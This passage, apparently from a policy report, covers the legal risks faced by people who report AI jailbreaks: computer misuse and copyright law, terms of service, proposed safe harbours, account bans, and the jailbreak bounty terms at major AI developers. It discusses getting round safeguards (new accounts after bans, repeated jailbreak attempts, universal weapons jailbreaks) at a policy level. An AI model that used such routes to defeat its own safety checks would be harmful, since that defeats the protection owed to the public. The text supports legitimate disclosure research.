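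Others kept looking for flaws but stopped reporting them. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, call this stockpiling. It may be the most dangerous result, because the flaw stays unfixed and the researcher becomes a target for thieves and people offering bribes. Three interviewees said someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and silence, according to disclose.io's account of the study, *Above the Parapets*. One respondent to the 2017 survey had kept a flaw secret for a decade.

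Park's recruitment notice, *Research on legal risk experiences*, asked for people who had had to "think seriously about legal risks". The study therefore cannot measure what share of researchers have such experiences, and Pisaniello and colleagues state that their data do not support comparisons of that kind. But it does refute the strongest sceptical position, that legal chill is only a rumour among hackers.

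Interviews by the Center for Democracy & Technology in 2018 suggest that legal threats may not be the only reason researchers hold back. The Center spoke to 20 researchers, half of them academics, and found some of them through referrals from the first few. *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (Schneier, 2018) reproduces the Center's summary, which lists technical and ethical limits on their work as well as legal ones. Some researchers had decided not to release tools because criminals might use them. Many people would call that good judgement, but a survey could easily record it as a chilling effect.

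### Computer misuse laws

The best-known legal risk in the United States comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to get information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also allows private lawsuits. According to *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024), the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, so someone who has permission to use a computer does not generally break the law by using the computer for a forbidden purpose.

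Park and Albert's reasoning suggests that an ordinary jailbreak falls outside the act, though they do not discuss AI. A researcher who opens an account and types a prompt is using access that the developer granted, even if the developer dislikes the prompt. The risk grows if the researcher continues after the company sends a letter ordering them to stop, because some courts have treated such a letter, together with the terms of service, as a sign that permission has ended. Opening a second account after a ban could raise the same problem, as could a jailbreak that makes an AI agent fetch another customer's files.

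Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the CFAA. The policy does not bind the courts or stop a company from suing if it can plausibly claim at least $5,000 in harm. Some courts have counted the cost of investigating the intrusion towards that sum. Britain's Computer Misuse Act raises similar worries, and *Above the Parapets* reports that the government committed in late 2025 to revising it.

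### The ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress aimed it at people who copied films and music, but software is also copyrighted, so the ban can apply to a researcher who gets past the encryption on a device. Nearly half of the researchers in the Center's interviews saw Section 1201 as a significant risk, and few felt able to judge what it allowed.

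It is uncertain whether section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act applies to jailbreaks. A safety classifier is a technical measure, but it mainly controls which answers a user gets, and the law protects only copyrighted works. Park and Albert explain that a lock on purely factual information cannot create liability under section 1201. An answer about how to make a dangerous chemical may be little more than factual information. A researcher who extracted the model's own software or the text of a copyrighted book would be in a weaker legal position.

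A temporary exemption for good-faith security research, which the US Copyright Office reviews every three years, covers testing on a "lawfully acquired device", or on someone else's computer with the permission of its owner or operator. It suits a researcher who buys a Hospira pump or a Chevrolet much better than one who tests a hosted AI model, because the model runs on computers the researcher has not acquired. If a jailbreak did count as circumvention, the researcher would probably need the developer's permission to use the exemption.

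### Terms of service

Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers in the latest interviews named contract law as a risk far more often than any hacking statute. Testing a product often means breaking its terms of service, and some terms also restrict what users may publish about it. Some researchers the Center interviewed avoided products with such terms, while others thought the terms were unenforceable and worked on the products anyway.

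This risk is hard to avoid with hosted AI, because users must accept the developer's terms to open an account. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms for popular models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into the models' vulnerabilities, as Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. Courts are more likely to enforce website terms against people who have created an account, although the rules vary by state.

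Breaking a contract is not a crime in itself, and a company usually has to show what the breach cost it. That may be very little when a researcher has typed some prompts and posted a screenshot. An NDA is more dangerous, because courts usually enforce agreements that people have deliberately signed. Park and Albert warn that a bug bounty offers no protection unless the company also promises not to take legal action.

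A public demonstration adds the risk of a defamation claim. In 2017 the password company Keeper sued the journalist Dan Goodin, alleging false statements in his report of a flaw in its software. St. Jude had made a similar claim against Muddy Waters. Someone who announces a jailbreak that the developer denies, as Pliny did with Fable 5, would want to be sure of every detail.

Many researchers know these rules only roughly. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), an interview study in the EU, found that some researchers did not know how the law applied to their work, while others assumed they were complying. A researcher may therefore abandon a legal project in the mistaken belief that it is forbidden, or pursue an illegal one without being deterred. Changing the law would help these researchers only if they heard about the change.

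### Why companies keep their legal remedies

Software companies have long argued that the chilling effect on research is exaggerated. In 2014 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed a research exemption from the DMCA, arguing that the exemption's supporters had offered very little evidence that researchers had abandoned work. It also said that almost all software companies already had processes for working with outside researchers. The criticism of the evidence was fair at the time, and it prompted the 2017 study. The claim about companies was weaker, since only 18 of the 53 companies in the study's main analysis had a public disclosure policy.

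A stronger argument is that a company cannot know in advance who is acting in good faith. One company that refused a researcher permission in 2017 objected to a "blanket request to waive the rights" it had under the DMCA. Another said its contracts with other parties prevented it from agreeing. Several companies that agreed told the researcher to stay away from other customers' data. A company that gave up all its legal remedies would have less protection against someone who took that data and called it research.

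Someone testing whether an AI model will help build a bioweapon has to type much the same requests as someone who wants to build one, and the developer sees only the requests. A developer could promise not to sue researchers who report what they find while keeping the option, which it might reasonably want, of suing people who sell jailbreaks to criminals. US prosecutors' policy already makes a similar distinction.

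Companies also say they need time to protect their customers, as Volkswagen argued in court. That argument was weaker for Cisco, which had released its fix three months before the talk, and it would usually be weaker still for the developer of a hosted AI model.

Legal threats can also be bad for business. In Park and Albert's experience, organisations with mature security programmes are less likely to make them, because they know that people who expect a lawsuit stop sending reports. Most threats therefore come from companies with less security experience, which may be the ones that need outside testing most. Hiring a lawyer sometimes makes a threat go away, and 73% of the threatened respondents in Doe and Whittaker's survey had consulted one. A researcher without an employer or university may have to pay for that advice before knowing whether the threat is serious.

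## Safe harbours for good-faith researchers

Companies seldom agree when researchers ask for permission to test their products. When Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked 75 companies, only 15 agreed. A safe harbour gives permission in advance to anyone who follows published rules. Software companies have offered safe harbours for years, and some governments have written similar protections into law or prosecution policy. Most of these protections cover ordinary security flaws, but it is often unclear whether they cover jailbreaks.

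### What the clauses do

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted a safe harbour for AI companies to adopt, in which the company makes four legal promises. It applies to anyone doing good-faith research who follows the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, with or without a university post. The research can investigate any behaviour of an AI system, including behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, so the safe harbour would cover jailbreaks.

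| Area of law | What the company promises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | To make no claim under Section 1201 of the DMCA for bypassing its technical protections | Claims by other copyright owners |
| Computer misuse | To regard the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws | Prosecutors make their own decisions |
| Contract | To waive terms of use that would forbid the research | Other companies' terms |
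| Lawsuits by others | To make it known that the researcher acted in good faith | The lawsuit can still go ahead |

The promise about computer misuse may help even against a prosecutor, because it is hard to prove that access was unauthorised when the computer's owner says it was allowed. But a company cannot authorise everything. In some countries, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments to write their own rules for that kind of testing.

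A safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who qualifies. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Researchers would not know whether they were protected until the company had seen their findings, when it might have most reason to withhold protection. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies give up this discretion.

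### What governments offer

In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Ilona Cohen dates the US copyright exemption for good-faith security research to 2015. Carmakers and software companies had opposed it. At first it covered only consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, and most of it took effect a year late so that other agencies could prepare. The Copyright Office dropped the list of devices in 2018. The exemption protects researchers only against Section 1201 claims, so a company can still sue under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

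In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must take care to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

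*DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*, a law firm's note on JD Supra, questioned how much the policy would change in practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that the federal policy does not affect US states' anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the CFAA. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak that produces racist text exposes a "security flaw".

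Some European countries go further. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for flaws in Belgian systems without the owner's permission, as long as they mean no harm and do no more than necessary. Under the current law, they must send a first notice within 24 hours of finding a flaw and a full report within 72 hours. They also need the national cybersecurity centre's consent to publish, so a researcher who gave a surprise public demonstration would lose the protection.

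Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect good-faith researchers. To qualify, they must report flaws immediately, seek no financial gain beyond their normal pay, and delete, within ten days of the fix, any data they obtained. The Netherlands relies on guidance to prosecutors, who ask whether the researcher served the public interest and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Malta had no comparable protection when police acted against the students who reported flaws in the FreeHour app.

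Britain has not yet changed its law. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, the cybersecurity bill before Parliament in July 2026 did not contain the defence researchers had asked for. The defence under discussion elsewhere would exclude bug bounty hunters.

A pending American case could also weaken company safe harbours, because they depend on how courts define authorisation. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an appeal court must consider whether an AI agent breaks the CFAA when it uses a customer's account with the customer's consent but against Amazon's wishes. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that the agent stands in the customer's place and is therefore authorised. If the court disagrees, researchers who test with AI agents may need more explicit permission from companies.

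### Suspended accounts and cautious researchers

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney responsible for the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody outside the group can check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons.

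The case the paper does describe is that of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce pictures very close to existing works. Midjourney banned him, then banned the new accounts he opened to finish the project, without refunding his subscriptions. Suspensions like these can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

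Researchers who had not been suspended also held back. Some waited to see what happened to the first people to try a method, then copied whatever had proved safe. Others shared their results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and kept sensitive findings from the public for longer. These accounts came from people who had chosen to do safety research, so they leave out anyone whom the risk had put off entirely.

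Researchers concentrated much of their testing on models from Meta and OpenAI. They could download Meta's Llama models and attack them on their own computers, with no risk that a company would suspend their access. OpenAI's models were popular and easy to reach, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. A company with strict enforcement could therefore receive less outside testing even if it never threatened a researcher.

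The paper also compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. Four of its findings are relevant to how a suspended researcher would have fared.

| Company | Safe harbour | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some reasons | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
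| Meta | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | None, but allowed stress testing | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

Midjourney offered appeals but suspended more researchers than any other company that the authors knew of. An appeals process is therefore weak evidence of how a company treats researchers. An appeal is also hard to argue when the company has not explained what the user did wrong.

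### The proposal for two safe harbours

A legal safe harbour would not have helped Southen keep his account, because a company can close an account without suing anyone. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a technical safe harbour as well. Companies would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even when the findings were against their interests. They would review research proposals promptly and independently, hear appeals, and restore any account closed by mistake.

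In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

The paper suggested two ways to tell researchers from attackers. In the first, universities and non-profits would approve researchers before they began, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power with academics. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. In 2023 the University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

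In the second approach, the company would review a case only after its systems flagged an account. Researchers would register their plans beforehand, including which forbidden topics they meant to test and when. The company could check whether the flagged requests matched the plan and whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution. It could still suspend the account if it had doubts, but the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

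More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support of safe harbours. In its post about the letter, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, argued that account closures can deter researchers even without a legal threat, because researchers need the same accounts for other work.

OpenAI had already responded to an early draft in January 2024 by widening its safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the limits of both terms were unclear. Cohere permitted adversarial attacks if researchers reported any violating output, but made no explicit promise not to sue.

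### The Copyright Office's decision

Some of the same researchers also asked the US government for a Section 1201 exemption. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned in June 2023 for one covering research into bias in generative AI. Others wanted it to cover any research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for discrimination and sexual imagery. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), from the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, records that the council and the academics wanted an exemption "not limited to security or safety". The existing exemption already covered security, and they wanted to protect research it left out.

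A trade association for app developers called the request far too broad. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover disc players, because manufacturers were adding AI to them. Opponents also said the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which a copyright exemption could not change.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) agreed with them on the last point and recommended refusal, although the Office called the research socially important. The Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 28 October.

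The Office's main reason for refusing was good news for anyone who tests jailbreaks. The Office concluded that the usual methods of AI research do not bypass the kind of access control that Section 1201 protects:

- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban still enters a valid password, so the login system works as intended. Most district courts that have considered the question take the same view of valid passwords.
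- **Rate limits.** A limit on how often someone can send requests asks the user to wait, and a researcher who spaces out the requests is complying with it.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** The model processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt. Almost endless harmless prompts also pass the filters, so the filters do not work as a lock on the system.

The Office said that Section 1201 does not forbid opening new accounts after a ban, but stressed that it was not endorsing the practice. Such accounts could still violate the CFAA or the company's terms.

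NTIA, which advises the Office on these exemptions, disagreed in part, arguing that a jailbreak could count as circumvention if it made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. It also gave weight to researchers' accounts of a chilling effect. The Office replied that nobody had named a project that Section 1201 had stopped.

This was a fair criticism of the evidence before the Office. One study that the council cited, *Masterkey*, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. But the researchers did not mention fearing a copyright claim. They also tested jailbreaks on four other chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and reported no trouble. The Office accepted that people could show a chilling effect without having been sued, but it wanted a concrete example.

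Longpre and colleagues had also cited OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*. When the newspaper sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into the company's model amounted to hacking. The Office found no clear link between the dispute and Section 1201. The allegation shows that an AI company may describe testing as hacking when that helps its legal case, but it is a poor guide to how OpenAI treats independent researchers, because the newspaper was suing the company.

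The Office also worried that if it exempted only some kinds of AI research, courts might infer that the rest was illegal. An exemption for tests on other people's servers would also have differed greatly from earlier ones, and the companies running those servers would have had to pay for the computing power.

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning, because a researcher threatened under Section 1201 could now cite it in reply. They also noted that it did not create an exemption, and that a researcher who broke encryption to study bias might still be liable. The Office's opinion is not a court ruling, so a judge could reach a different conclusion.

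Researchers could try again in 2026, with the first comments on new exemptions due on 7 December. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption among those supporters asked to keep. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so security research should stay protected until October 2030.

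### Company promises in 2026

In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. An adopter treats good-faith AI research as authorised, promises not to sue, waives conflicting terms of service and agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them. The safe harbour covers more than security flaws, but it applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns and controls. A shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model could therefore authorise tests of its own chatbot but not of the model underneath.

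Large developers still tend to prefer that researchers get permission in advance. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids users to jailbreak its models into producing harmful output without its prior authorisation. The policy allows approved testing but does not protect someone who finds a jailbreak without approval and reports it afterwards.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) make a stronger promise. They agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, which should rule out closing the evaluators' accounts. The evaluators must respect users' data, avoid creating serious risks to the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The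 company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This is close to the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and the limit on delay also addresses indefinite embargoes. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The promise covers only evaluators the company has accepted, so a pseudonymous hacker like Pliny would probably get no protection.

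### Do safe harbours lead to more research?

There appears to be no published before-and-after study of whether a safe harbour increases the amount or quality of AI safety research. Longpre and colleagues believed the benefits would outweigh the risks, but wrote that the trade-offs needed more empirical analysis.

The existing evidence supports a technical safe harbour better than a legal one. *Masterkey* ran only a small experiment on Ernie because of rate limits and the risk of suspension, so a promise to leave the researchers' account open might have produced more data. Southen, however, finished his project despite suspensions that made it more expensive.

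The U.S. Copyright Office listed many published studies of jailbreaks on commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard. Researchers did not need a comprehensive safe harbour to do this work. But the list omits abandoned studies and cannot show how many more researchers would have completed with better protection.

The effect of OpenAI's change in January 2024 would be hard to measure by counting the studies of each company's models before and after that date. Several rivals did not change their terms at the same time and could serve as a comparison, but OpenAI's models were already the most popular to test and its enforcement was already lax. HackerOne's safe harbour may allow a better comparison if companies adopt it at different times. The study would have to consider the severity of the reported flaws as well as their number, because a safe harbour that attracted hundreds of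 trivial reports could slow the repair of serious ones. It would also have to exclude companies that started paying for reports when they adopted the safe harbour.

Some valuable testing requires privileged access as well as protection from punishment. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute such access before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, *Policy Pulse* reported. A public safe harbour would not have given outsiders that access, but it would let more people look for flaws after release.

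### Would attackers hide behind them?

The main objection to safe harbours is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do, which a court can judge afterwards. Someone who sells a jailbreak to criminals or never reports it has broken the rules and can still be sued. A safe harbour also removes little deterrence, since attackers who hide their identity have less reason to fear a lawsuit than researchers who publish under their own names.

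This reply works well for the legal safe harbour but less well for the technical one, because account suspensions can stop an attack while it is under way. Suppose, using invented figures, that each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success. An attacker whose account is closed after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a protected account and 500 attempts is almost certain to succeed. A finding of bad faith would come too late if the answer had already helped someone make a weapon. Suspensions are so damaging to research for the same reason, since an honest tester with only 20 attempts would usually miss the flaw. Attackers can open new accounts, which narrows the difference, but this takes time and money.

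Prior approval would remove much of this risk, because an attacker would have to deceive a university as well as the AI company. Under a technical safe harbour, the company could also keep its safety classifiers on, block dangerous answers and monitor the account without closing it.

But approval through institutions leaves out many of the people who most need protection. In Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' experiment, independent researchers were much less likely than academics to get permission from companies. A technical safe harbour that required a university affiliation would not protect them, and one that required a registered research plan would exclude a hobbyist who found a serious jailbreak by accident. Companies could let such people appeal a suspension and promise to restore their accounts if they had reported the flaw promptly and caused no harm.

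## Which jailbreak reports AI companies accept, and on what terms

A hobbyist who finds a serious jailbreak by accident may have nowhere to report it, because many AI companies have no channel for such reports. Most of the others wrote their reporting rules for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, but only if the finder agrees to keep them confidential.

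### An audit of 264 companies

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the reporting rules of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They chose the companies from product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner, then searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web for each company's policy.

Ninety-six companies (36%) had no apparent way to report a flaw, not even an email address. Another 21 gave only a contact address. About 16% had a vulnerability disclosure policy that offered no money, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms lacked a channel most often, at 68%. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models lacked one, so the overall figure overstates the problem for someone who has jailbroken a well-known chatbot.

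Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. These policies were more detailed than the others: 65% gave a response time, against 31% of policies that did not mention AI, and 67% had a safe-harbour clause, against 18%. In total, roughly 54 companies, or one in five of the whole sample, had a safe-harbour clause. Mentioning AI probably did not cause the difference, since companies with well-developed policies were also more likely to have thought about AI. A safe harbour may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak that the policy excludes.

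Piao and colleagues then counted how often policies accepted or excluded each kind of AI flaw. Some of the results were:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
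| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Only three of the 11 mentions of jailbreaking treated it as eligible. With so few mentions, one company changing its policy would move that share by nine percentage points. The policies that don't mention jailbreaking may matter more to researchers, because they make up at least 37 of the 48 that discussed AI.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

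Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws of various kinds, not just jailbreaks. Eight said the reports showed too little impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google argued in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully fixing the problem may be "completely infeasible".

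A jailbreak may well fail on the second attempt, but a company can write a rule that allows for this. For example, OpenAI's safety bounty accepts attacks that hijack another user's AI agent if they work at least half the time. Google's point about the user's own session is fair when the result is a rude joke, but much weaker when the answer helps someone attack a hospital, because the attack harms people outside that session.

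Judging by the table, companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own intellectual property, but are more reluctant to accept reports of flaws that would harm strangers, as the economic model of disclosure predicts. A more innocent explanation is that security engineers can check whether an attacker reached a database, but may be unable to judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. Eight companies in the audit, including OpenAI, sent AI reports to a separate channel that offered no reward, which may mean that they wanted different staff to read them.

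The companies that did pay for AI flaws generally paid at least as much for them as for ordinary flaws. Of 33 bounties with public prices, 20 paid the same for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less for AI flaws.

### How the policies changed

Piao and colleagues also used archived web pages and platform records to find 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. Of these changes, 38% defined what researchers could report and 19% defined what they could not. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel company Tripadvisor refused reports about its AI product. Seven companies revised their rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

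Piao and colleagues compared this record with 320 public incidents involving the companies and with research papers from four security conferences. (The number of papers is 260 in the abstract but 359 in the method section.) About 70% of the mentions of AI in company policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers. They concluded that the companies' handling of AI flaws lagged behind both research and real-world incidents.

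Companies responded to jailbreaks much sooner than to model extraction attacks. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Jailbreaks spread on social media after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and companies changed their policies more often the following year. This fits the idea that public demonstrations pushed companies to open reporting channels, but many companies were also launching their first chatbots then and would have needed new rules anyway.

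A company may have accepted AI reports under its general terms before it wrote a rule for them, so a late rule does not mean the company was late to fix flaws. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They date the first policy to accept prompt injection to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, although the term came into general use only in 2022. The order of the earliest changes is therefore less certain than the surge after 2023.

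Company policies also cover different problems from those in public incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which is more likely to include a chatbot's offensive remark than a security flaw that a company quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track these problems, though they do not argue that bounties should cover all of them.

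### Terms at the leading developers

Paying for jailbreaks is a recent practice. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had three programmes for reporting jailbreaks, two of which paid.

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can report | Reward | Publication |
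|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Covered by an NDA |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological, chemical and similar weapons | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

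In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks. The company may make an exception if a flaw leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. It will not pay for a jailbreak that makes the model swear or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine.

OpenAI takes reports of jailbreaks involving dangerous biology through a private programme. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got answers to all five of its test questions. Its NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but kept the application process and the NDA.

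Anthropic has more channels, which a researcher could easily confuse. Its general *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models but invites people to email reports of jailbreaks. The public bounty terms it published in May 2026 do much the same but give a different email address. In those terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. But it tells researchers to reveal nothing until it gives written permission, and sets no deadline for its decision. It also keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. It is unclear whether any of these terms apply to someone who emails a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are outside the bounty programme.

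The weapons bounty grew out of Anthropic's pre-release tests of its safeguards. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers to attack classifiers not yet in public use. In May 2025 the company also began accepting reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks that people had found on social media or public forums. So Anthropic uses public demonstrations as a source of information, even though it does not let participants in its own bounty demonstrate jailbreaks publicly.

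The cyber programme, which Anthropic launched after the June 2026 suspension, has much more open terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA and can also tell other affected companies about the jailbreak. Anthropic also promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic has published a draft of the scale it uses to grade these reports. The company scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which the company can later raise but not lower.

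Anthropic plans to use a severity scale in deciding how to respond to jailbreaks. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for being easy to find, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential may get zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets zero overall, however well known it is. If Anthropic follows the scale, publicity will speed up its response only when the jailbreak is useful to attackers.

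Google has no comparable programme. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of AI that were possible with other tools. That October, the company launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws. The new programme excluded jailbreaks, although Google encouraged people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

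Google's objection that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix is a reasonable argument against paying for each one, because the company could end up paying many times for variants of one weakness, but it is a weak argument against an unpaid reporting channel for researchers.

Google relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain how they elicited it, and they get no acknowledgement. A separate form for unlawful content warns that Google may take no action. These tools may help Google count bad answers, but they are poorly suited to a detailed report of a universal jailbreak.

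Meta's bounty covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. An xAI contact file lists HackerOne for reporting ordinary security flaws and a safety team email address for reporting jailbreaks.

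### Secrecy before and after a fix

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised nearly all of these arrangements. A researcher who finds a jailbreak for biological weapons must either sign an NDA or have no safe, official way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers who post their findings on X instead. A commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments show how an NDA could lead to more public demonstrations, though they are too few to establish how many skilled people stay away.

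There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the company has blocked it. Anyone who learns an unblocked jailbreak for biological weapons can use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post such a method on social media. But they object to NDAs that have no end date. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent.

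There is some reason for secrecy even after a fix, because a method that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model, or on Claude itself after small changes. That justifies withholding the prompt and the dangerous answers, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected companies earlier.

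The companies also decide how serious each report is. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers and has contacts inside them, yet he and Barton-Cooper write that companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs. An independent researcher would have less influence than FAR.AI. Gleave and Barton-Cooper both work in AI safety testing and would benefit from better access, but the published terms support much of their complaint about NDAs. Their complaint about hidden grading is weaker for Anthropic's cyber programme, because its grading scale is now public.

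### Liability as a reason for silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may avoid replying to reports because they fear lawsuits. If a jailbreak later helps someone cause harm, a victim might sue the developer for negligence. A written record that the company knew about the jailbreak would help the victim's case. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting risks.

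The two authors point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism. This is evidence that OpenAI cared about liability, but it does not show that any report went unanswered because of liability.

Silence would also be an unreliable legal defence, because the researcher still has a copy of the email and an automated reply helps to prove that it arrived. A court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated and made an imperfect repair, so liability could encourage repairs as well as silence. A shortage of staff would explain an unanswered email just as well as fear of liability.

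### What policies can prove

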